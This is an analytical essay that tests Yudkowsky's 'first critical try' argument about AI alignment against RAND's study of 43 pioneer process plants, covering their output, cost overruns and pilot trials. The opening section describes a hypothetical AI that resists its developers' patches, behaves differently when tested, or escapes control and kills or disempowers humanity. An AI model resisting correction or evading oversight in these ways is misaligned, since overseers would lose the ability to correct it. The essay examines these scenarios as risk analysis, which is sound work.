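# First-of-a-Kind Industrial Plants and the Claim That AI Alignment Must Work on the First Critical Attempt

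## The claim that alignment must work on the first critical attempt

AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check or correct it. Some researchers argue that for a sufficiently powerful AI, alignment must succeed the first time it matters, because a failure would leave nobody able to try again. Critics dispute this claim, and there is little direct evidence from AI either way because nobody has yet run a system that powerful.

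Other technologies do have a history of first attempts, and that of chemical, energy and nuclear plants is among the better documented. A pioneer plant, or first-of-a-kind plant, is the first commercial-scale plant to use a given technology. Its owners hire experienced engineers, spend years on the design, often test the process at small scale, and then see how it performs at full size. The outcomes of these plants, and how much the builders could have foreseen them, provide limited evidence about how well careful people do when they build something for the first time.

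### What Yudkowsky claims

The best-known version of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022 he published a numbered list of reasons to expect such AI to kill everyone. Item 3 is that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at operating an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned AI at that level would kill everyone and there would be no second try.

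The threshold depends on what an AI can do, regardless of the date or the product. Yudkowsky's examples of an AI past it include one that can design deadly molecular machinery and has permission to build it, one that lacks permission but can get onto the internet and pay a person to assemble it, and one that can hack enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, links the phrase to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Here, "first critical attempt" covers both uses and means the first operation of an AI that could prevent any further attempt if it is misaligned.

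Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for success. He wrote in the same list that he was not asking for mathematical proof of safety or for an AI with exactly human values. He would settle for a powerful AI that carried out some huge engineering task with less than even odds of killing more than a billion people. This affects any comparison with industry, because a chemical plant that disappointed its owners by making only 70 percent of the product they wanted would count as a success by a standard this loose.

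There are really three assertions here, and they need different evidence.

Part of the claim is that nobody can undo the failure. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas for alignment hold up, as they have with other hard problems. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people), Yudkowsky (2026) responds to the objection that many mistakes along the way would be survivable. He agrees, but argues that a project can get only one try overall even if most of its steps allow for correction. For example, a founder gets many tries at designing a good athletic shoe but usually only one at the shoe company.

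Another is that the decisive conditions are new. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes two periods. Before, the AI is too weak to kill its makers or resist their corrections, so they can test it and survive the result. After, it is strong enough. The makers have to align it Before, and the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they could not safely test. The supplement gives the example of a proposal to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of the country. A trial run as mock dictator of a town would reveal little, because other people could still beat Bob up and take the job away, which they couldn't do once he had an army.

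An obvious reply is that developers could trick a weaker AI into believing it could take over and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick. They draw a parallel with Newtonian mechanics, which had made an enormous number of successful predictions but fails at speeds near that of light. The only advance hints of this failure were small oddities, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

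A comment under the 2026 post defines "critical" and "first" separately. "Critical" means that failure is unacceptable, and "first" means that earlier attempts differed in ways that matter, which is a question of degree. Launching the first rocket to leave the atmosphere is very much a first attempt. Launching a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts to the space station and back hardly counts as one, even with different astronauts aboard. On this account, developers can make the decisive attempt less of a first by running realistic tests, and less critical by adding layers of monitoring and redundancy.

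The last assertion is that lessons from weaker systems may not be enough. *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another supplement to the book, illustrates this with the submersible *Titan*, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, had fitted the carbon-fibre hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges, and cited them in reply to people who expected the hull to fail. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges registered a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The vessel made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard. OceanGate had measured the change in strain but lacked a theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to interpret it.

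OceanGate's submersible is a slightly awkward example, because the company's director of marine operations told management in 2018 that monitoring would not be enough, and lost his job. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone knew, but they think AI is a worse case because specialists could guess the submersible's fault in advance and confirm it from the wreckage, while nobody today could do the same for an AI's thoughts.

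The claim allows that people can learn something beforehand. Yudkowsky grants in his 2022 item that researchers can gather all sorts of information from systems too weak to kill them, and in his 2026 post he argues at length against the reading that they can learn nothing. He uses the example of the Mars Observer, a NASA probe lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. He writes that earlier missions had taught engineers a good deal and that the probe might have failed sooner without them. But the engineers had not learned enough to get the probe to Mars. One defender in the comments compares the confusion to telling a painter that sales bring in money when the painter asked whether this month's sales would cover the rent.

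The remaining disagreement is about transfer, meaning how far lessons from smaller or weaker systems hold for larger or stronger ones. Another commenter fairly objects that the post doesn't establish how much transfer to expect for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede, in the Before and After supplement, that engineers occasionally get something right the first time when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. That leaves open how often engineers succeed this way and how much understanding they have when they do.

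### Viking 1

The 2026 post opens with Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in July 1976 for an expected mission of 90 days and was still sending back pictures and weather data six years later. Because nobody could repair it in person, its designers had made it able to receive new software by radio.

Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), explains how that link came to depend on a single part. One of the lander's two receivers had failed, and the other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, a dish that must point at Earth to work. All commands to the lander and signals from it now relied on a stored program that aimed the dish and was good until 1994.

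By January 1982 three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. Experts who reviewed the problem that August recommended a new charging routine, which would among other things discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. Controllers sent up the commands in November 1982. The new routine went into the part of the computer's memory that held the antenna's pointing data, and the dish turned away from Earth. (Yudkowsky's post has the antenna losing the Viking orbiter, but controllers had switched the orbiter off in 1980 and the lander was by then talking to Earth directly.)

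The team first suspected a tripped battery switch and needed about a week to find the real cause. They then used an old simulation of the lander to work out where the dish would point if the lander used battery settings as angles. They transmitted at 80 kilowatts, hoping to get through even with the dish facing the wrong way. They sent 312 commands on one day in February 1983 but never regained contact with the lander.

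Engineers had also loaded a second safeguard in January 1982, a routine that would make the lander transmit by itself after about eight weeks without hearing from Earth, in case its last receiver died. But the signal would have gone out through the same misdirected dish, and the team heard nothing when they listened for it. In April 1983 JPL announced in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* that it probably could not restore contact.

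Yudkowsky concludes that a mechanism for correcting errors does not help when the error is in the mechanism itself. He compares the lander's radio link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. The parallel for AI is a system that developers expect to patch after release, but that has a fault which makes it resist the patch. The case illustrates irreversibility very well, but it is close to useless as evidence of how often such failures happen, because one lost lander is not enough to estimate a rate, and this one had already outlived its planned mission many times over.

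### Why look at industrial plants

The same goes for the post's other main examples. Yudkowsky chose them because they failed, which is reasonable for explaining an idea, but readers cannot use them to estimate how first attempts usually go. That estimate requires cases collected without knowing the outcome, or at least without selecting for it.

Plants come closer to this than most technologies. For the RAND Corporation study *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) asked companies for figures on their plants, including monthly output for the first 30 months. They told the companies not to pick a plant solely because it had gone badly or well. The companies still made the final choice, so the sample is not random, but it is much better than a list of famous disasters.

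Plants also resemble the AI case in some important ways. They are complicated, serious people design them with a lot of money at stake, and small versions usually come before large ones. But they are a much easier problem in two respects. Engineers understand the chemistry and physics inside a plant far better than researchers understand the inside of an AI model, and a distillation column won't behave differently because someone is testing it, as an AI model might.

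A process plant makes its product by passing material through a chain of connected units that heat it, react it, separate it or cool it. Oil refineries are the familiar example, and others make the raw materials of plastics, or extract metals from ore. In a car factory a worker can put a bad door to one side. In a process plant the output of each unit is the input of the next, usually without a pause, so trouble in one place quickly starves or floods the rest. (Engineers usually class nuclear reactors separately, though a reactor raises many of the same questions when its design is new.)

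### From the laboratory to full scale

A plant project runs through five stages, according to Merrow and colleagues, whose plants took the following times over them:

| Stage | Main work | Average months | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Establish that the process is feasible | 25 | 0–170 |
| Project definition | Settle the size, layout, flows and main equipment | 14 | 0–54 |
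| Engineering design | Turn sketches into plans a contractor can build from | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | Put the plant up | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | Find and fix faults until the plant runs | 7 | 1–34 |

The stages overlap because construction usually begins when the design is less than half finished, though the owner of a pioneer plant may wait until the design is nearly complete. The zeros are for standard plants that needed no research and for a few projects that skipped definition.

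Work starts at the laboratory bench, and may include a small unit that tests one part of the process in batches. During project definition, the engineers write down the heat and mass balances, the equations for how much energy and material enter and leave each stage of the plant. These determine the size of all the equipment. Suppose a reactor takes in 100 tonnes an hour and the designers expect 80 to leave as vapour and 20 as sludge. If the real split is 70 and 30, the condenser downstream is too big and the sludge tank is too small, because it should have been half as large again.

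If the bench work leaves too many such numbers uncertain, management may pay for a pilot plant, a small version of the planned plant that links all or several of its key units. Pilot plants are expensive enough to hurt a project's economics, so companies tend to approve one only when they cannot get the design information otherwise. Some firms dislike the risk of a large scale-up (the step from a smaller working unit to a larger one) and will build a pilot for anything new, while others are comfortable going straight from the bench to commercial size.

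Scale-up is risky partly because a vessel's volume grows faster than its wall area. Doubling every dimension gives a vessel eight times the volume but only four times the wall area. A reaction that loses heat easily through the wall of a small vessel may therefore overheat in a large one, even though the chemistry is the same.

To start up a plant, operators first run the equipment on air, water or another safe substance, then bring it to working temperature and pressure, and only then let in the real materials. Most of the plants finished start-up within four months, but a minority took far longer and raised the average to seven. Equipment can break or prove inadequate, and operators can make mistakes, but Merrow and colleagues found that design faults were generally the most serious problem. The owner may have to redesign and rebuild part of the plant, and in some cases the plant never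 reaches its intended output. Major design failures happened almost exclusively in pioneer plants.

They explain that doing something new creates uncertainties. The team identifies some of these and gives them extra attention, but the rest cause trouble. Such problems tend to look obvious afterwards, as in one remark they quote, "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." When a highly innovative project runs without problems, they think it took luck as well as skill.

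### Three meanings of failure

People call a plant a failure for at least three reasons, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A first-of-a-kind plant may cost too much. Cost growth is the rise from its estimated cost to its actual cost. Merrow and colleagues exclude increases caused by general inflation, strikes, bad weather and owners changing what they want built, so the remaining growth comes mostly from what the estimators did not know about the plant itself. For example, they count the extra cost if a pump turns out to be inadequate and the owner has to buy a more expensive one.

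A first-of-a-kind plant may produce less than its design capacity, which is the output its designers intended. Performance is actual output as a percentage of design capacity, counting only product of acceptable quality. A plant designed to make 100 million pounds of a chemical a year has a performance of 60 percent if it makes 60 million. Output lost to weak demand or a shortage of raw material doesn't count against it.

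A plant may also cause serious harm, meaning deaths, injuries or lasting contamination. The RAND figures do not cover this, and neither of the other measures can substitute for it, because a plant can cost three times its estimate and never hurt anyone, or meet its production targets for years and then explode.

Only serious harm looks much like what Yudkowsky fears. High costs and low output bear on his claim less directly, by testing whether competent engineers can predict from small-scale results how the full-size plant will perform. Owners can usually recover from both. They repair the plant, or somebody applies what was learned to a follow-on plant, a later one using the same technology. Merrow and colleagues point out that a pioneer plant that runs badly may still pay off handsomely if its successors run well. Even after a fatal explosion, investigators can examine the wreckage and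 engineers can change the next design. No plant failure has been irretrievable in the sense Yudkowsky means, so plants can provide evidence about new conditions and about transfer, but not about having no second attempt.

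## How well 43 pioneer process plants ran

In the late 1970s the US government was preparing to subsidise plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale, and the Department of Energy wanted to know how much such plants would actually cost and produce. Too few existed to study, so Merrow and colleagues collected figures on the most similar plants they could find, which were recent chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. They examined what the plants cost, how much they produced once they had had time to reach steady operation, and whether anyone could have predicted that output from the plans.

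### The sample

Thirty-four firms supplied usable figures, among them Dow, Du Pont and Exxon's engineering arm. They accounted for well over half of US chemical sales in 1978. For each plant, a firm had to fill in about 400 items, which on average took six months and cost $10,000. RAND also had to promise not to publish anything that would identify a plant. RAND received figures on 58 plants. The figures for 14 were too incomplete to use, and one of the remaining 44 plants had no output figures, which left 43.

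The average plant cost $175 million in 1980 dollars and had five or six steps. A step is a unit that changes the material chemically or physically, and it may contain several large pieces of equipment. A step is new if its chemistry or a major piece of its equipment has never been used commercially before. The average plant had 1.7 new steps.

RAND had asked for large plants with some technical novelty, and preferred those handling liquids or solids to those handling only gases, because fuel plants would share these features. The sample therefore has more new technology than the plants built in a typical year. The researchers also kept some ordinary plants for comparison. Nine of the 43 had no new step, so only the other 34 are pioneer plants in the strict sense.

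Merrow and colleagues measured the plants' performance over months 7 to 12 after start-up. Leaving out the first six months keeps ordinary start-up problems from counting against a plant, since the firms had planned on start-up taking about three and a half months on average. They stopped at twelve months partly because many plants were too young to have longer records. They don't think the cutoff loses much information, because a plant that still runs badly after a year usually needs expensive rebuilding before it will run well.

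When companies estimate a plant's profitability, they normally assume it will produce 85 to 95 percent of its design capacity and lose the rest to maintenance. Merrow and colleagues count 85 percent or more as good performance and 50 percent or less as poor.

### What the plants produced

On average the plants made 72 percent of what their designers intended, and 22 of the 43 missed the 85 percent goal.

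| Output in months 7–12, as percent of design capacity | Share of plants | Number of plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 7% | 3 |
| 26–50 | 16% | 7 |
| 51–75 | 21% | 9 |
| Above 75 | 56% | 24 |

Firms later officially lowered the capacity of many of the ten worst-performing plants. Most of the firms reported losing money on these plants. Running at half capacity is very costly because the owner has paid for the whole plant. Merrow and colleagues calculated that the owner of a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale-oil plant could earn a 15 percent return by selling oil at under $40 a barrel if the plant ran at 85 percent of capacity, but would need over $60 if it ran at 50 percent.

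Individual plants often ran far above or below the average. The standard deviation was about 30 percentage points, and it did not shrink over the first year. Twenty-one plants ran at 85 percent or better and ten ran at 50 percent or less, so a forecast of 72 percent for every plant would have been off by at least 13 percentage points for those 31.

(One number in the study does not fit. The text gives average output as about 63 percent in months 7 to 9, with only marginal improvement in months 10 to 12. But for the two quarters to average 72 percent, output would have had to jump to 81 percent in the second. The 72 percent is the safer figure, because the averages for different groups of plants add up to it.)

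The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 percent of design capacity, while those with at least one averaged 66 percent. The type of material made an even bigger difference. The 15 plants with a solid as their main raw material or product averaged 49 percent, and only two reached 85 percent. The 28 that handled liquids and gases averaged 84 percent, and 19 reached that level. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that engineers occasionally get something right the first time. Plants handling liquids and gases, where the theory is good, succeeded more often than that, though some of those 19 contained nothing new.

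### The performance equation

Merrow and colleagues compared output with 26 characteristics of the plants and their development. Plants with more new steps tended to produce less, with a correlation of −0.67 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship). The strongest correlation, 0.76, was between output and the percentage of the heat and mass balances that designers could take from earlier commercial plants. Without such data, designers had to calculate the balances from theory, which could be wrong.

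Simple correlations can mislead, because a plant with one kind of trouble often has others too. The researchers therefore used multiple regression, which finds the weights that bring a sum of several characteristics as close as possible to the real outputs. They settled on four:

performance = 85.77 − 9.69 × (number of new steps) + 0.33 × (percent of heat and mass balances known from earlier plants) − 4.12 × (waste-handling difficulty) − 17.91 (only if the plant handles solids)

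Waste-handling difficulty is the company engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble they had with waste while developing the process. With everything else equal, each new step lowers output by nearly ten points, and each additional 10 percent of the balances known from earlier plants raises it by about three.

One imaginary plant handles solids, has four new steps, draws 20 percent of its balances from earlier plants and has a waste rating of 3. Another handles liquids, has one new step, draws 80 percent of its balances from earlier plants and has a waste rating of 1.

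| | Solids plant | Liquids plant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.77 | 85.77 |
| New steps | −38.76 | −9.69 |
| Balances known from earlier plants | +6.60 | +26.40 |
| Waste-handling difficulty | −12.36 | −4.12 |
| Handles solids | −17.91 | 0 |
| Predicted performance | 23% | 98% |

Both could easily count as first-of-a-kind plants, and an owner using the usual assumption would have expected about 90 percent from each. Some of the real plants did as badly as the imaginary solids plant. The real plants that ran at less than 40 percent had four or more new steps, and their designers could take very few of the balances from earlier plants.

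The equation came within ten percentage points of the actual output for 32 of the 43 plants, and its worst miss was between 20 and 25 points. Because it is linear, it gives unrealistic answers at the extremes. It predicts negative output for a bad enough solids plant, and 119 percent of design capacity for a liquids plant with no new steps, no waste trouble and every balance known from earlier plants. Plants sometimes exceed their design capacity, because owners may deliberately oversize the equipment, but usually not by that much.

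### Why these four characteristics

The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than their share of all its steps did. The steps run as a chain, and any major one can stop the rest. Suppose each new step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and proven steps almost always work. Four new steps will then all be working about 66 percent of the time, whether the plant has five steps or fifteen.

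The data are consistent with this. Once Merrow and colleagues had accounted for the number of new steps, the total number of steps did not help them predict output, which suggests that the proven steps rarely failed. An inexpensive step can stop a plant as completely as an expensive one, and the share of the plant's cost that went on new technology was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of only −0.33.

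The researchers expected the balances to matter but were surprised by how much. They had thought of the balances as another measure of novelty, yet they were barely related to the number of new steps. The number of new steps alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in output, and adding the balances raised this to 80 percent.

They suspect that the balances reflect where in the chain the new step is. If the last of ten steps is new, designers can take nearly all the balances from earlier plants. If the first is new, they must guess what will come out of it, and all the equipment downstream may be the wrong size, even if equipment of that type has worked for decades.

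This also accounts for much of the trouble with solids. Solids plants in the sample had only slightly more new steps than the others and slightly worse waste problems. But their designers could take just 26 percent of the balances from earlier plants, against 69 percent for liquids and gases. Put through the equation, that difference is worth about 14 points of output. Handling solids costs another 18 points for reasons the other terms don't capture, and new steps and waste together add about five. (The total slightly overshoots the actual gap of 35.)

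Merrow and colleagues strongly suspected that the underlying cause was poor theory, since engineers understood much less about how solids behave than about liquids and gases. Bell (2005), writing from the chemical company DuPont in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes*, largely agrees. Powder in a silo can hold together like a solid and then, as it leaves, trap air and run like a liquid, so the equipment below can't control the flow. Its behaviour may depend on the particles' whole history. Engineers have few general laws to work from, and each generation ends up repeating the last one's experiments.

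*A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (Merrow, 1986), a follow-up RAND report on plants that process solids, adds that the main problems were physical and mechanical. Moving the material and keeping it from wearing out the equipment caused more trouble than the chemistry did.

Waste handling is the hardest of the four to interpret. Merrow and colleagues could not decide whether it measures novelty or is a feature of certain processes. Waste problems were more common in plants that brought a technology to the United States or Canada for the first time. The researchers think strict environmental rules may be the reason, because a process that worked abroad could need a new way to handle its waste.

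Output had a correlation of 0.09 with design capacity and 0.07 with total cost, both indistinguishable from zero. Merrow and colleagues don't explain why size didn't matter, but it may be because a plant is a chain of steps, and a small plant with four new steps has more untried parts that could fail than a large plant with only familiar ones. These correlations use a plant's absolute size, not its size relative to earlier plants. Merrow and colleagues counted a large scale-up as a kind of unproven technology and asked firms about it, but they don't report how it related to output. The correlations therefore don't show that big scale-ups are safe.

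A planner could judge all four characteristics once there was a basic diagram of the process, long before construction. In that sense the disappointments were foreseeable, and companies that assumed 90 percent for a plant with four new steps were ignoring the number of new steps, which they could easily have counted. But they could not have used the equation to predict what would break. The owner of the imaginary solids plant could have used it to predict about a quarter of the planned output, but the engineers would still have had to find the faults by running the plant.

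Owners could also have avoided some of the risk. Many plants in the sample had several new steps that did not depend on each other, so owners could have introduced them one at a time in successive plants. They used them all at once because they wanted the best technology available. Sometimes owners had no such choice, because the new steps only made sense as a set.

### Trials at small scale

Some of the firms had built pilot plants, but Merrow and colleagues still counted a step as new if nobody had used it commercially, however well it had run in a smaller unit.

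They also found no link between output and the type or size of any pilot facility. This is weak evidence that pilots don't help. The researchers admit that their data on pilots were patchy, and because companies tended to build a pilot only as a last resort, the hardest processes were probably the ones that got them. If a pilot raised a difficult plant's output from 40 percent to 70, the plant would have the same figure as an easy one that reached 70 percent without a pilot.

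Each new step lowered output by almost ten points on average, even though at least some of these steps had already run at small scale. The owners did not learn enough from those trials to make new steps perform like established ones. Merrow and colleagues concluded that a demonstration plant should use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant to reduce the risk much. They thought that anything smaller probably would not provide a sound basis for predicting performance.

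Merrow (2024), in *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects*, gives better figures on pilots, drawn from the records of Independent Project Analysis, the consulting firm he runs. In chemical processing, pilot plants that included the whole process gave designers the essential data they needed 70 percent of the time. Cheaper units that tested only a few steps did so 40 percent of the time. These figures measure information, not output, but they show that a trial can fail even at the limited job of supplying data, and Merrow points out that nobody would need to build a pilot if its success were guaranteed.

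Small trials mislead in ordinary ways. A small crusher may break rock into a different mix of sizes than a large one. Bell mentions laboratory workers who dry a product on filter paper and carry it by hand, which gives unrealistically good results and delays finding the problems machines will have with it.

The test material may also be too clean. In a recent project to recycle a type of plastic, the chemistry worked so well on simulated waste in the laboratory that the company went straight to a commercial plant. Halfway through the project, it found that real plastic waste contained cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum. The process could not handle one of the contaminants, and the company had to stop and build a pilot plant.

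Some teams try to make up for missing data by overdesigning the plant. Merrow describes a biofuels project that skipped its pilot to save time. Deposits had fouled the laboratory reactor, so the designers added a second reactor. They knew that real raw materials could contain substances that would disable a catalyst, but they could not list them all, so they added more catalyst. Well into detailed engineering, they accepted that they could not make the heat and mass balances add up and paused the project indefinitely. Overdesign helps when designers know roughly what might go wrong and by how much, but this team did not know.

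Large jumps in scale can succeed. One process in the same records went directly from the bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger, and the plant worked. But the process had only two new steps and handled only liquids and gases.

Bell gives several reasons why companies still skip pilots despite the discouraging published figures. Many have never read the figures. Others know the figures but discount them, because they are averages and most engineers think they are better than average. An engineer who insists on a pilot for his part of the process may look timid or uncooperative when the rest of the team is ready to build. Sometimes the hurry is reasonable, because a pilot takes many months and a competitor may reach the market first.

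### The second plant

Merrow and colleagues expected follow-on plants to do markedly better than pioneers. By the second plant, the steps are no longer new, the first plant has supplied real heat and mass balances, and someone has dealt with the waste. If the owner of the imaginary solids plant built another with no new steps, 90 percent of the balances known and a waste rating of 1, the equation would predict 93 percent instead of 23.

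This is a rather optimistic deduction. The study does not follow any technology from its first plant to its second, and the best evidence for the improvement comes indirectly from the nine plants with no new steps. In the equation, a step also counts as proven once a commercial plant has used it, even if it worked badly there. Merrow and colleagues warn that if a pioneer plant performs very poorly, its owner may learn little or nothing that helps with later plants.

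They attach three conditions to the improvement. The second plant must come after the start-up and early operation of the first. What the first plant's operators learn must reach the people who design and run the second. And the second plant's designers must avoid major changes they don't need, since an "improvement" may add a new step with its own problems.

A government or company that wants many plants quickly may be tempted to break the first condition by designing the next few while the pioneer is still under construction. Merrow and colleagues thought this would probably sacrifice many of the opportunities to learn. Finishing the pioneer's design removes much of the uncertainty about what a plant will cost, but the risk that it won't run properly stays about the same until the plant is operating well.

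Merrow was still making the point in 2000, when he wrote, in a passage Bell quotes, that it was "extremely imprudent" to start designing a second version before the first had been shown to work. Bell adds that seeing a first plant can create false confidence. After months or years of running a bad plant, its operators may feel sure that they know how to fix the next one and see no need for a trial. But they may not know whether the fix works by itself, let alone how it will affect the steps downstream.

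### How far to trust the figures

The sample is small, and firms volunteered for it. Those that declined said their engineers were too busy, their records were poor or the information was too sensitive. A company embarrassed by a plant could have given any of these reasons, so some of the worst plants may be missing. But RAND also favored novel plants and plants that process solids, which makes the results look worse than they would for process plants in general. We can't tell which effect is larger, so the 72 percent should not be taken as a rate for first attempts beyond these plants.

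The sample also includes only plants that were finished. Owners drop many projects after the laboratory work or during design, and some of those technologies would have failed at full scale. Plants that owners abandoned a few months after start-up are probably missing too, because the analysis needed a full year of output figures. The study therefore shows how well plants ran when their owners had examined the plans closely and decided to go ahead.

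The equation's R-squared, the share of the variation in output that it accounts for, is 0.90, which is remarkably high for data of this kind. But the researchers measured the fit on the same 43 plants that they had used to choose the four characteristics and set the weights. An equation fits the cases used to build it better than new ones, especially when it was chosen as the best of many candidates. The typical error of 9.3 points therefore understates the error to expect when predicting the output of a new plant.

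Chance alone can't explain the result, though. If all 26 characteristics had been random numbers, an equation using every one of them would have had an average R-squared of about 0.6 with 43 plants, and one using only the best four would have had a lower R-squared. New steps and balances are especially hard to dismiss as chance, because the researchers expected new technology to matter before they saw the data, and an equation with only these two characteristics has an R-squared of 0.80. The evidence for the waste rating looks weaker, because it is one of ten such ratings and the researchers had no strong reason to expect it to matter.

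The rating is also an opinion, which the engineers gave after they knew how the plant had turned out. Those who had struggled with a plant for a year may well have remembered its development as harder than it was. Merrow and colleagues found that engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point when they rated projects still in development, so the scale is usable, but hindsight could still have affected the original ratings. Outsiders can't redo the analysis because the plant data are confidential.

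### Later evidence

RAND clearly meant people to use the equation. Horvath (1983), in *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual*, explains how to gather the information for a new plant and estimate its cost and performance. Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987), in *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, tried the method on a proposed power station that would have generated electricity by passing a hot conducting gas through a magnetic field (magnetohydrodynamics). They found the results reasonable, but had no operating station to compare them with. No one seems to have published a test of the 1981 equation's predictions against the actual output of a different set of plants.

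Two later samples, which Merrow analysed and Bell summarises, test the general pattern. In the earlier one, of 37 plants, those fed with raw solids were making less than 40 percent of design capacity at the end of their first year. In the later one, of 508 plants from 1996 to 1998, the figure for raw-solids plants was 77 percent, although plants fed with liquids and gases still did better. Some of the increase may be real progress, but Bell cautions that the later plants may have contained less new technology.

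Merrow's 2024 paper uses the largest sample, just under 1,300 projects that were innovative to some degree, about thirty times the number in the 43-plant study. It comes from the same researcher, and from a firm that sells advice on avoiding these problems, so it is not an independent check. New steps were again associated with lower output in the second six months, and solids again made things worse.

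In the 2024 paper, each new step lowers output by 2.6 percent for liquids and gases, about a quarter of the 1981 figure, and by nearly 8 percent for uniform solids. The 1981 equation deducts the same amount for solids however many new steps there are, but in the newer data the loss grows with each one. For a solids plant with three new steps that is otherwise average for its kind, the 1981 equation predicts about 37 percent of planned output. In the 2024 paper, such plants average 65 percent if their raw material is uniform and less than half if it is mixed, like ore straight from the mine or household waste. The mixed group also has the most plants that never worked.

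The 1981 findings have held up in direction but not in their exact weights, which is about what one would expect from an equation fitted to 43 plants. One new step is much less risky for a company making ordinary liquid chemicals than the original equation implied.

Combining proven steps in a new way looks more harmful in the newer data than it did in 1981. Merrow and colleagues had expected such combinations to cause trouble, but they found only a weak correlation with low output, which disappeared once they took the plants' other characteristics into account. In the later records, each new combination lowers output by 4.7 percent, after allowing for new steps, and adds half a month to start-up. Merrow reports that project teams often don't regard these plants as innovative, because every part of them has worked somewhere else.

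## Why builders misjudged the cost of new plants

When engineers estimate what a plant will cost, they usually attach a range, such as plus or minus 20 percent, to show how wrong they think they could be. Comparing that range with the final cost tests whether builders know how uncertain their estimates are, which output figures don't test. Merrow and colleagues collected enough old estimates to make this comparison for 40 of their 44 plants.

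The researchers had 106 usable cost estimates, from one to five per plant. Before measuring cost growth, they converted all figures to 1980 dollars and adjusted nine estimates because the owner had later changed the plant's size or products. They also removed the effects of wrong guesses about inflation, and of regulations, strikes and storms that came after an estimate.

People in the industry often blamed such events for overruns. Merrow and colleagues expected regulation to matter a lot because environmental and safety rules changed rapidly in the 1970s, but they found that estimators had anticipated most of the changes. Before the adjustments, the average estimate covered 73 percent of the final cost, and outside events accounted for only about a quarter of the shortfall. For a plant that ended up costing $100 million, the average estimate would have been $73 million. Inflation, new rules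 and bad luck would explain about $7 million of the difference, and the other $20 million would be cost growth.

### Estimates at each stage

With outside events removed, the estimates compare with actual costs as follows.

| Stage of the project | Customary range | Average estimate, as percent of actual cost | Standard deviation, in points | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | ±40% | 49 | 23 | 7 |
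| Between research and the end of project definition | ±30% | 62 | 23 | 18 |
| End of project definition | ±20% | 78 | 15 | 30 |
| Engineering at least 30% complete | ±10% | 83 | 12 | 27 |
| Engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 93 | 8 | 24 |

A typical plant cost about twice what its developers had estimated during research. Even the last estimates, which engineers prepared during construction with firm equipment bids in hand, were about 7 percent too low on average.

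The errors were also lopsided. Of the 106 estimates, the largest overestimate was only about 10 percent too high, while the worst underestimate was less than a fifth of the actual cost. If the engineers had merely been uncertain, they should have greatly overestimated the cost of some plants too.

Writers on estimating variously suggest that from 80 to 100 percent of estimates should fall inside the customary range. If the errors at each stage roughly followed a bell curve, the averages and spreads in the table imply that only about a third did. This is poor even for a difficult kind of forecast, especially with errors attributable to outside events excluded.

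An owner who knew about the bias could have doubled every estimate from the research stage. That would have made the average about right, but it would also have doubled the standard deviation to 46 points. The owner would still not have known which plants would cost three times the original estimate and which would cost only a little more.

### Why the errors ran in one direction

An estimator prices what the designers have drawn. In a new process, some of the necessary equipment isn't on the drawings because nobody knows yet that it's needed. Later, the engineers find that they need a unit to remove impurities, a more expensive alloy that resists corrosion, or storage tanks to keep the rest of the plant running while one step is down. These discoveries almost always add to the cost.

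Engineering and construction firms usually assume a cost of zero for anything that isn't readily apparent, according to Kubic (2014) in *Construction Cost Growth for New Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report that also covers other large projects. This biases their estimates low, because any equipment they miss can only add to the cost.

Early estimates are also often for a hypothetical site, known in the business as "Anytown, U.S.A." Merrow and colleagues found that this site routinely seemed cheaper than any real one. Planners may have been imagining an ideal site, or other companies may already have built on the best ones. A vague design also leaves room for optimism. Once a designer has specified a pump, the estimator has to price that pump, but until then he can assume that a cheap one will do.

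Some people also had reasons to prefer a low figure. The developers of a process wanted to sell it, and they often had little experience of building plants. Owners distrusted the developers' estimates and usually reworked them before use.

### The cost equation

As with output, Merrow and colleagues looked for facts available early that would predict how far an estimate would fall below the actual cost. The best measure of novelty was the share of the estimated investment that would be spent on technology never used commercially.

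They added the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble impurities caused during the development of the process. Impurities build up when a plant recycles material, and can corrode equipment or disable a catalyst. Complexity is the number of steps in the plant, whether new or not. They measured how complete an estimate was by the percentage of three items it included: land, the initial stock of parts and catalysts, and the cost of staff before the plant opens.

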